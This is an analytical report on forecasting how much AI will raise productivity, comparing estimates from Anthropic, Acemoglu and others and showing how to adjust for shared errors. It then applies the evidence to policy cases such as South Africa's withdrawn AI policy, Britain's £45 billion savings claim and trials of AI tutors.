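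Suppose AI can help with tasks that take up 30% of working time, people use it for half of that work, it succeeds 80% of the time, and each success saves 40% of the task's time. This saves 4.8% of all working time, so output per hour rises by 1/(1 − 0.048) − 1, or about 5%. Spread over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth in output per hour.

The success rate belongs in the formula only if the time saving was measured on successful uses alone. A randomised trial compares average times across all tasks, including those where the AI failed, so discounting its result for failures would count them twice.

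This method assumes that people keep doing their tasks in the same proportions. A teacher who plans lessons five times as fast still spends the same hours in the classroom. Anthropic's main calculation instead uses Hulten's theorem, a standard rule for adding up gains across an economy:

gain in output per hour = sum over all tasks of [share of wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI)]

If AI saves 80% of the time on tasks that take up 10% of working hours, the simple method gives a gain of 8.7% and Hulten's theorem gives 16%. The second figure is larger because the theorem allows for people shifting towards the tasks that AI has made quick. If AI saves only 20% of the time on those tasks, the two methods give almost the same answer, about 2%.

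### Why two calculations differ by a factor of 15

In November 2025 Anthropic used Claude's time estimates to calculate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. It assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and the models would not improve, and it warned that the figure was not a prediction.

Claude estimated both the time savings and how each occupation divides its week between tasks. Software developers accounted for 19% of the total gain, so Anthropic's check against recorded times for software work tested the estimates behind about a fifth of that gain.

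Anthropic revised the calculation in January 2026. Multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate lowered the total from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations with the chatbot and 1.0 for requests sent by other companies' software. Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. Allowing for bottlenecks (essential tasks that AI does not speed up) reduced the two figures to 0.8 and 0.6. But if workers can easily switch to the tasks AI speeds up most, the original 1.8 rises to between 2.2 and 2.6.

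Anthropic's choice of which tasks to count matters more than any of these. The January sample was ten times as large as the first, so it included many more rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. It explains in a footnote that it chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, and that counting every task with at least 15 appearances would have given about 5. So the second estimate of 1.8 doesn't independently support the first.

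The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller estimate in 2024. According to the essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he drew on OpenAI-led exposure ratings, which suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another study, which suggested that automation would be profitable for 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives his result as about 0.07 percentage points a year of growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together), or 0.7% over ten years. Dividing 0.7% by 4.6% gives an average cost saving of about 15% on an affected task. Acemoglu based the savings on early trials of AI at work.

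Anthropic's estimate of a 1.8-point gain in labour productivity corresponds to a gain of about 1.1 points in total factor productivity, roughly 15 times Acemoglu's figure. With a time saving of 80%, Anthropic's result implies that AI affects tasks worth about 11% of wages, 2.4 times Acemoglu's share. Its gain per affected task is about six times Acemoglu's. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI saves on each task, which depends on how long the work would have taken without it.

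Both calculations have weak inputs. *AI Economics* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not separately check whether using AI is worth the cost, because people who already use Claude for a task have presumably decided that it is. That assumption is reasonable for current users but less so for everyone else. Acemoglu's 23% could easily be too low for chatbots, which cost little to try. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that his calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth. Neither calculation includes faster scientific research, which could matter more than time saved on existing tasks.

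### Where the forecasts stand

Acemoglu still doubts that large gains are near. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he thinks they would require something close to artificial general intelligence. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs. Karger and colleagues report its result as a total gain of 1.5% by 2035, and also cite a range from the OECD.

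Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI to add about 1.5 points a year over a ten-year transition, according to The National (2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is in between. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

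| Forecast | What it measures | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Productivity and GDP | about 0.15 |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity in countries with high AI exposure | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, failures counted | Labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Furman, July 2026 | Labour productivity | about 1 |
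| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Productivity | about 1.5 |

These forecasts are not independent of one another. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and several others start from the same OpenAI-led exposure ratings.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median forecast in each group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year by 2030, compared with about 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence on adoption and time savings would therefore narrow the range of their forecasts more than another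 capability test would.

### How many studies are there really?

Because pooling does not remove shared errors, 50 studies that rely on the same model's time estimates are worth far fewer than 50 independent ones. When all the studies are equally precise and the errors of any two correlate at r:

equivalent number of independent studies = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of studies. With k = 50 and r = 0.2, the result is 50/10.8, or about 4.6.

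| Studies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of studies cannot exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.2 a thousand studies count as fewer than five. The width of a forecast's range is inversely proportional to the square root of this number. Fifty studies that count as 4.6 therefore give a range about 3.3 times as wide as 50 independent ones would. An estimate that seemed accurate to within 5 percentage points is accurate only to within about 16.

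The studies' errors have a correlation, r, of 0.2 when the error they share is typically only half as large as each study's own error. Forecasters cannot measure r from how closely the studies agree, because an error that shifts all their results together creates no disagreement. Instead, they have to judge r from how the researchers did the studies, or try several values.

Adding studies with different sources of error helps more than adding studies of the same kind. Suppose ten of the 50 studies use recorded times instead of a model's estimates, so their errors are unrelated to those of the other 40. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.2 within each group, the 40 count as 4.5 independent studies and the ten as 3.6, for a total of 8.1.

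### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

1. Group the studies by what they share, such as a data source, a measuring model or a set of participants. Two meta-analyses of the same trials belong in one group.

2. Correct each group's average for known biases and write down the size of each correction. A forecast of learning gains, for example, should start from the bias-adjusted average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

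3. Widen the range for errors that the studies share, using the formula above. Add the real variation between workplaces or schools if the forecast is for a single one of them.

4. Compare the result with figures that no AI model produced, such as national accounts, exam results or company sales.

In the second step, the corrections go in both directions:

| Problem | Usual correction to AI's estimated benefit |
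|---|---|
| Journals published mostly positive results | Down |
| People guessed how much time AI saved them | Down |
| Transcripts left out the time spent checking AI's work | Down |
| The trial tested an older model | Up |
| Heavy users refused to work without AI | Up |
| The control group secretly used AI | Up |

A study may understate AI's current effects, because a trial can take a year to run and publish, and the model it tested may be out of date by then. Upward corrections are easy to forget because critics usually look for exaggeration. Anthropic's January report used conversations from before its Opus 4.5 model. If newer models raised the success rate from about 67% to 90%, the report's estimate would rise from 1.2 points to 1.6.

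Losing heavy users from a trial can matter even more. PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeed more often than newer ones. Suppose a fifth of workers use AI heavily and save 50% of their time, while the rest save 10%. The true average saving is 18%, but a trial would measure 10% if the heavy users refused to join. METR's second trial with programmers had this problem, although its size is unknown.

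### A forecast from start to finish

One example is a forecast of how much AI will add to US labour productivity growth in an average year from 2027 to 2036. The first input is the share of working time spent on tasks AI can help with. The ratings that Yin and colleagues compared ranged from 14% to 51%, so 15% and 50% are reasonable low and high values, with 30% in the middle.

The four positive trial results that Anthropic cites show time savings of 14% to 56%, with a median of 33%. Other trials found no saving, which is a reason to use a lower figure, but all of them used older models, which is a reason to use a higher one. A central estimate of 40% assumes that the improvement in models matters more than the trials that found no saving. The low estimate is 14%, and the high estimate is 55%, which is roughly Claude's estimate of 80% reduced to account for failures.

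The last input is the rise in the share of this work that people do with AI. Only the rise counts, because current productivity already reflects current use. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, but many of them used it for only a small part of their job. Furman told Yicai that most companies had not yet used AI on a large scale and that perhaps 10% were already getting big gains. Rises of 25, 50 and 75 percentage points are guesses that cover a wide range of outcomes.

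| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time on tasks AI can help with | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time saved on those tasks, failures included | 14% | 40% | 55% |
| Rise in the share of that work done with AI | 25 points | 50 points | 75 points |
| Working time saved by 2036 | 0.5% | 6% | 21% |
| Added productivity growth per year | 0.05 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

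The outer columns are too extreme to use as the range, because all three inputs are unlikely to be low, or high, at once. A better method takes the natural logarithm of high/central for each input, calls the results a, b and c, and combines them:

combined distance = √(a² + b² + c² + 2r(ab + ac + bc))

The upper end of the range is the central time saving multiplied by e raised to this distance. The lower end is the central time saving divided by e raised to the distance calculated from central/low. If the errors in the inputs are unrelated (r = 0), the range is about 0.1 to 1.3 points a year. They are probably related, though, because rapid progress would raise both time savings and adoption, and a model that exaggerates AI's abilities could inflate both exposure and time saved. With r = 0.5, the range is about 0.1 to 1.8 points. If the forecaster gives each input an 80% chance of lying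 between its low and high values, the result is also roughly an 80% range.

This forecast covers only time saved on existing work. A forecaster who expects AI to invent valuable products or speed up science should raise the upper end and say by how much.

### What the national accounts can settle

Productivity grew 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Adding the central forecast of 0.6 points gives 2.1%. The latest official figure, for the year to the third quarter of 2026, is also 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

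The match is a coincidence. Furman calculates that growth has also averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

In November, Furman described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He also estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Those gains come from extra spending, so a forecaster should not treat them as evidence that AI saves workers time.

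In July Furman guessed that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Acemoglu's forecast ten-year gain, converted to labour productivity, is about 1.2%. If Furman is right, more than two-fifths of that gain has already occurred, and Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low.

Other readings of the same economy differ. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks a productivity take-off has begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to total factor productivity adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, which grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. A single year of either measure is weak evidence, because both fluctuate a lot.

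Companies also report little effect so far. In a survey of executives described by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), 91% said AI had not affected their productivity in the past three years. On average, the executives estimated that AI had added a total of 0.24% to sales, and expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years. These are self-reports, but at least the first figure agrees with the national accounts.

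National accounts can rule out some forecasts much sooner than others. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A steady gain of 1.8 points would stand out from that variation within about two years, but a gain of 0.6 would take about 11. The accounts could therefore soon count against the highest forecasts, while the low and central forecasts will remain hard to tell apart for most of the decade.

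A forecast of AI's effects also needs a test whose result depends on AI. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. If growth averaged 2.1% up to mid-2026, Brynjolfsson would need an average of only about 1.2% for the rest of the decade. That is slower than growth in the 2010s, so he could win even if AI added nothing from now on. A better test would compare industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

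Official figures have biases too. RAND explains that they can miss quality improvements and the value of free services such as chatbots. This would hide part of AI's benefit, but statisticians also missed some of the value of search engines and smartphones. Measured growth is too low only to the extent that the unmeasured value is growing faster than before.

### Forecasters who consult AI

Forecasters now use AI too. Furman ran the simulations of the data centre boom with Claude Code. The simulations are fairly easy to check, because the Federal Reserve publishes the economic model and readers can change the assumptions on Furman's website. Asking a chatbot for a growth forecast is riskier, since there may be no calculation to check.

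Some evidence suggests that AI advice improves accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with a stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. The experiment found no consistent evidence that the advice made the group's forecasts worse by making them more alike, but six questions are too few to rule that out. The questions were also short-term, unlike a forecast of growth in 2036.

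If AI makes individual forecasts more accurate but also more alike, their average may not improve. If 69 economists make forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.2, their average is as reliable as that of 4.7 independent forecasters, and its typical error is 46% of one economist's. Suppose they all then consult the same model, which cuts each economist's typical error by a quarter but raises the correlation to 0.4. They now count as only 2.4 independent forecasters, and the typical error of their average rises slightly, to 48% of one economist's original error.

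Researchers can guard against this by asking survey respondents for a forecast before they consult a model and a revised one afterward, and by recording which model they used. If the revised forecasts cluster around the model's answer, researchers should treat that answer as one shared opinion.

### Forecasts of AI-driven AI research

Shared errors are a particular danger in forecasts of how fast AI will speed up its own development. A company's staff may use a model for their research, estimate how much time it saved them and have the same model estimate the savings from their transcripts. If the errors in three such sources correlate at 0.5, together they provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent sources.

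Bottlenecks also limit what faster coding can do. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.7 times as fast. Making coding ten times as fast raises that to 1.8. A forecaster therefore learns more from knowing how much time researchers spend waiting for experiments than from another estimate of coding speed.

Small differences in the estimated speed-up soon matter. METR's October assessment of Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of about 2 but treated 1.3 and 3 as plausible. Over two years at a constant pace, the company would make between 2.6 and 6 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If faster research also produced better AI researchers, the range would widen further.

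AI research has no equivalent of the national accounts that measure a country's output, but some of its results can be measured. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If research ran twice as fast and each discovery were as useful as before, models would become about nine times as efficient each year. If the yearly gain stayed near threefold, that would suggest that the speed-up is smaller than reported or that new improvements are getting harder to find. Forecasters should measure this gain on private test questions.

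## Using the evidence in policy

An official who is unsure usually still has to decide whether to publish a policy or sign a contract, whereas a forecaster can give a wider range. In South Africa, a government department published a policy without checking its references. In Britain, ministers turned a rough assumption about automation into a savings figure of £45 billion a year.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

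On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The cabinet had approved its release, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft proposed an AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable.

Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 reported that the draft cited nonexistent sources. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day, 26 April. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he calls unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

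How the invented references got into the draft is still uncertain. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament in May that two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without saying so. But Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish as background material, and would not confirm that the invented ones came from there. Either way, the department could have caught them by looking up each reference. ITWeb reports that Malatsi admitted nobody had done so. Checking all 67 references at five minutes each would have taken one person less than a day. Checking just ten, chosen at random, would have had a 64% chance of catching at least one of the six invented ones.

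The invented references may have had little effect on the proposals. Fasken, a law firm, expects the policy's direction to stay much the same because the draft followed a 2024 government framework that is still in place. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) points to gaps that accurate references would not have filled, such as who would pay for the compensation fund. Under Maxim Topaz's rule for scientific papers, the department might have corrected the reference list and extended the comment period, unless a proposal depended on an invented reference.

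Malatsi argued that the failure had compromised the draft's credibility. That is a fair reason for withdrawal, since people commenting on a policy need to be able to trust its sources, but an error that a day's work could have caught has delayed the policy by about a year. The department first planned to publish a new draft in January 2027. As of late October, the redraft was due to reach the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

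The department has appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the evidence and references, while its own staff write the new draft. It is also writing rules on disclosing and checking AI use. Malatsi said using AI was not in itself wrong, and that institutions should be able to check what staff submit instead of relying on them to disclose AI use.

Other governments have made similar mistakes. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended officials over a cabinet-approved white paper on immigration. Large parts of its reference list were unverifiable or fictitious, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes two more. A "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report from the US government cited studies that did not exist, and dozens of its footnotes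 contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. A report by the EU's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 (about 5%), by one count. The figure for the South African draft was 9%, but the European count may include real sources with broken links. The agency issued a corrected version instead of withdrawing the report.

### Britain's £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 the British government announced that digitising public services could save £45 billion a year. It attributed £36 billion to simplifying and automating work, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Only the £36 billion depends mainly on AI, so attributing the full £45 billion to AI misquotes the estimate.

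Ministers have described the method in slightly different ways. According to a ministerial note quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials took an internal Central Digital and Data Office analysis of central government, the health service and the police and scaled it up to the whole public sector. Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, refers to 350,000 roles in Civil Service data. If the data came only from civil servants, scaling it up would probably exaggerate the savings, because a nurse or a police officer spends less of the day on paperwork than most civil servants do.

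The technology department also told MPs that it had assumed AI could automate all routine tasks and 10% of non-routine ones, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025). As a formula:

share of work automated = routine share × 100% + non-routine share × 10%

Suppose 20% of public-sector work is routine. The formula gives 20% + 8%, or 28%. If AI could automate only half the routine work, the total would be 18%, and the £36 billion would fall to about £23 billion. The definition of "routine" matters just as much. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government knew either.

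The government's estimate is easy to confuse with those of the Tony Blair Institute, whose best-known figure came from GPT-4's ratings of tasks. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* traces another of the institute's figures and finds a much smaller one for the civil service alone:

| Estimate | Basis | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Government, January 2025 | CDDO analysis, scaled up | £45 billion |
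| Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty | CDDO finding that AI could automate about a third of tasks, applied to £176 billion of staff costs | £40 billion after costs |
| Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | GPT-4's ratings of tasks | £37 billion after costs |
| Parliamentary answer, civil service only | CDDO's work on automation | £4.8 billion |

The three large figures are not independent confirmation of one another, because the £45 billion and the £40 billion both rely on work by the same office. Connected by Data could not find that work in published form. Neither minister's description mentions a model rating tasks, so an official who checked only for AI use would have found nothing wrong with the £45 billion.

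Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". The ministerial note called £36 billion the conservative end of a range that reached £72 billion, and gave no date for the savings.

Saving time also does not automatically save money. If a benefits office clears its backlog faster, the public gets a better service but the pay bill stays the same. Davies said that saving £45 billion in cash would require large cuts to staff or investment, although better services could be worth that much without any cuts. According to Connected by Data, saving one minute on each of 143 million government transactions would free about 1,200 working years, worth roughly £29 million in junior salaries.

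The Treasury treated the figure more cautiously than ministers did in their speeches. It left the £45 billion out of its 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets, and instead required departments to find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29. In *Public Sector*, another written answer, Darren Jones (2025) called the figure a long-term estimate. A speculative estimate can reasonably prompt a government to look for savings, but a budget that counted on £45 billion would have fallen short if the estimate was wrong.

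*Rewiring the state* (2026), a June report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, names the "supposed £45 billion" saving as an example of hype. It warns that such projections weaken the government's case, demoralise civil servants and reward over-optimism. The committee's account of the government's reply, UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), does not mention the £45 billion. The government did say that its financial systems could not produce yearly figures for what each department spends on digital change. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the net saving, even afterwards. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that the government merged the technology and business departments in July, which has also made responsibility less clear.

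### The Copilot trials

The British government gave more than 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, for three months. Its press release of June 2025, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. According to a note at the end, participants estimated this saving themselves. The release mentions no comparison group.

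The headline of "nearly 2 weeks" a year doesn't match the figure of 26 minutes a day. Over 225 working days, 26 minutes a day adds up to about 13 working days, or more than two and a half weeks of work. Somebody may have read 13 working days as 13 calendar days. The release's other figure, that the trial gave back the equivalent of 1,130 full-time staff, fits 26 minutes a day.

The larger doubt is whether civil servants really saved 26 minutes a day. If they spend two hours a day on tasks with Copilot, saving 26 minutes means doing those tasks in about 18% less time. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them about that proportion of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. Civil servants do different work with different tools, so they may well have saved time, but the trial's large size would not correct the result if most of them overestimated.

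A separate Copilot pilot at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear productivity gain, Fudzilla reports. Both findings can be true. Staff may write emails faster but spend the time saved on work that isn't counted as output, or they may be wrong about how much time they saved. The pilot may also have failed to detect a gain of this size, since 26 minutes is only about 6% of a working day.

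Suppose output varies between staff by 30% of the average. A trial with 150 people in each group would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it would often miss a true gain of 6%. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error would be 0.4 points. If the government had given Copilot to a random half of its 20,000 volunteers first and measured work that both halves did, such as the number of cases each person closed correctly, it could have settled whether Copilot produced a gain of that size.

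The same press release cites research by the Alan Turing Institute that AI could "support" up to 41% of public-sector tasks, including up to 75% of the nearly 100 minutes a day that teachers spend planning lessons. A task that AI supports may still take most of the time it took before. If AI cut the supported planning time by a third, a teacher would save about 25 minutes a day, not 75.

### How much evidence should a policy need?

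Better trials take time, and researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, meaning costly or hard to undo. They propose four steps: list the risks, study how much AI increases each one, list the possible policies, and plan which policy would suit which circumstances. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar appeal to evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill.

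Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. If a company doesn't have to report failures, outsiders will find few of them, and the company can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to measure.

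A good record can also mislead when failures are rare but severe. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Even with a 20% chance of disaster on every launch, a shuttle would complete nine missions in a row about 13% of the time.

They also accuse companies of using calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. Five of Bommasani's group of 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of AI companies. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but people who honestly think a risk is small will also ask for more evidence.

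The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence to highly committal policies, and they too want incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues consider evidence indispensable, but they want governments to start with rules that produce it. They object that the four steps are too vague for anyone to tell when they are complete, and that a government could wait for them indefinitely.

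Both arguments have different implications when the weak evidence is about benefits. Microsoft's UK chief executive praised the 26-minute figure in the government's press release. A company that wants strict proof before a government regulates its product has no reason to want the same before a government buys it. If companies shape the evidence, as Casper and colleagues argue, officials should require more evidence before buying a product and less before adopting a reporting rule.

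A single test can cover both benefits and harms:

lowest probability that justifies acting = loss from acting if the claim is false / (loss from acting if the claim is false + loss from waiting if the claim is true)

With invented but plausible losses, it gives:

| Decision | Loss from acting if the claim is false | Loss from waiting if the claim is true | Lowest probability that justifies acting |
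|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report AI incidents | £2 million | £100 million | 2% |
| Ban a type of AI system | £500 million | £100 million | 83% |
| Try an AI assistant in one office | £0.1 million | £0.4 million | 20% |
| Cut staff budgets by the expected savings from AI | £900 million | £100 million | 90% |

This supports Casper and colleagues on cheap rules that produce information, and Bommasani and colleagues on expensive commitments. The formula works less well for catastrophes. If the loss from waiting were £100 billion, even a 0.5% chance would justify the ban, so the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of such probabilities are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. Their objection is strong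 against using the formula to justify a ban, but weaker against a reporting rule, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

### A procedure for officials

1. Trace each figure to its first source. Open that source, confirm that it contains the figure and note what the figure measures. If the trail ends at an unpublished analysis, as the £45 billion does, ask for the analysis or treat the figure as a guess. If two figures lead back to the same source, count them once.

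2. Ask what AI did in producing the figure. If a model rated tasks, marked tests or estimated time, ask how it did on a validation sample. Staff may not mention AI use, so check the references and calculations even when nobody has declared any.

3. Match the strength of the evidence to the cost of a mistake and the difficulty of undoing it. A three-month licence needs less evidence than a five-year contract, and a contract that depends on cutting staff needs the most, because experienced people may not come back. A break clause helps only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. The parliamentary committee has urged the government to use the break clause in a health data contract with the software company Palantir, and the government has neither agreed nor refused.

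4. Build a trial into the roll-out. Few organisations can introduce a new tool everywhere on the same day, so some offices or schools have to wait anyway. If chance decides which ones go first, those still waiting form a fair comparison group at little extra cost.

### Buying AI tutors for schools

Suppose an education authority with 100 secondary schools, each with 1,000 pupils, is considering an AI maths tutor. The tutor costs £40 per pupil a year, or £4 million a year for all the schools. The supplier offers a five-year contract and quotes a learning gain of 0.87 standard deviations.

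The 0.87 comes from a retracted meta-analysis by Wang and Fan. After adjustment for publication bias, better evidence shows an average gain of about 0.2 for AI in education generally and 0.5 for generative AI in mathematics. The average gain was only 0.09 in the mathematics trials where AI replaced a teacher, so the case for buying the tutor does not extend to cutting teaching posts. Officials should also ask whether the supplier's own trial used a test that resembled the tutor's exercises, and whether the model behind the tutor also marked the answers.

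Suppose the authority decides that a gain of at least 0.10 would be worth £60 per pupil a year, and counts anything smaller as worthless. A tutor that works then produces a net benefit of £2 million a year across all the schools, and one that fails wastes £4 million. The authority could sign for five years, or try the tutor in half the schools for a year and extend it to all of them only if it works:

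| Choice | If the tutor works | If it does not | Probability of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract for all schools | £10 million gain | £20 million loss | 67% |
| One year in half the schools, then decide | £9 million gain | £2 million loss | 18% |

The spread of results in past studies suggests that a tutor has roughly a 54% to 80% chance of reaching 0.10. The lower figure comes from research on AI in education generally. The higher one comes from research on mathematics and may be too high because some trials compared groups that were taught differently. The evidence is too weak to settle whether the five-year contract would be worthwhile, but easily strong enough to justify the trial. Signing for five years immediately would be better only if the authority were about 95% sure that the tutor worked.

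The trial has to be large enough to give a clear answer. The authority could draw lots to choose 50 schools to start in September, while the other 50 wait a year. If it tests 100 pupils per school, their earlier scores explain 70% of the variation in results, and 15% of the variation in scores is between schools, the standard error would be about 0.04 standard deviations. A true gain of 0.20 would then typically give an interval from about 0.11 to 0.29, which is above the 0.10 that the authority needs. With only 20 schools, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.4, so the authority still wouldn't know after a year whether to continue.

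The pupils should take a supervised exam without AI, and neither the supplier nor its model should write it. People should mark it, or check a random sample of a model's marks, without knowing which schools had the tutor. As in the Medly trial, pupils without the tutor should be free to use other tools, including chatbots, but the authority should ask how many do so and what for.

Before the first lesson, the authority should publish the outcome it will use to judge the tutor and the gain it requires. The contract should let the authority keep the usage records, leave after a year without penalty, and publish the result whatever it is. A supplier may have a good reason to refuse the last condition, such as protecting trade secrets, but other school authorities would then hear about the tutor mainly when it had worked.
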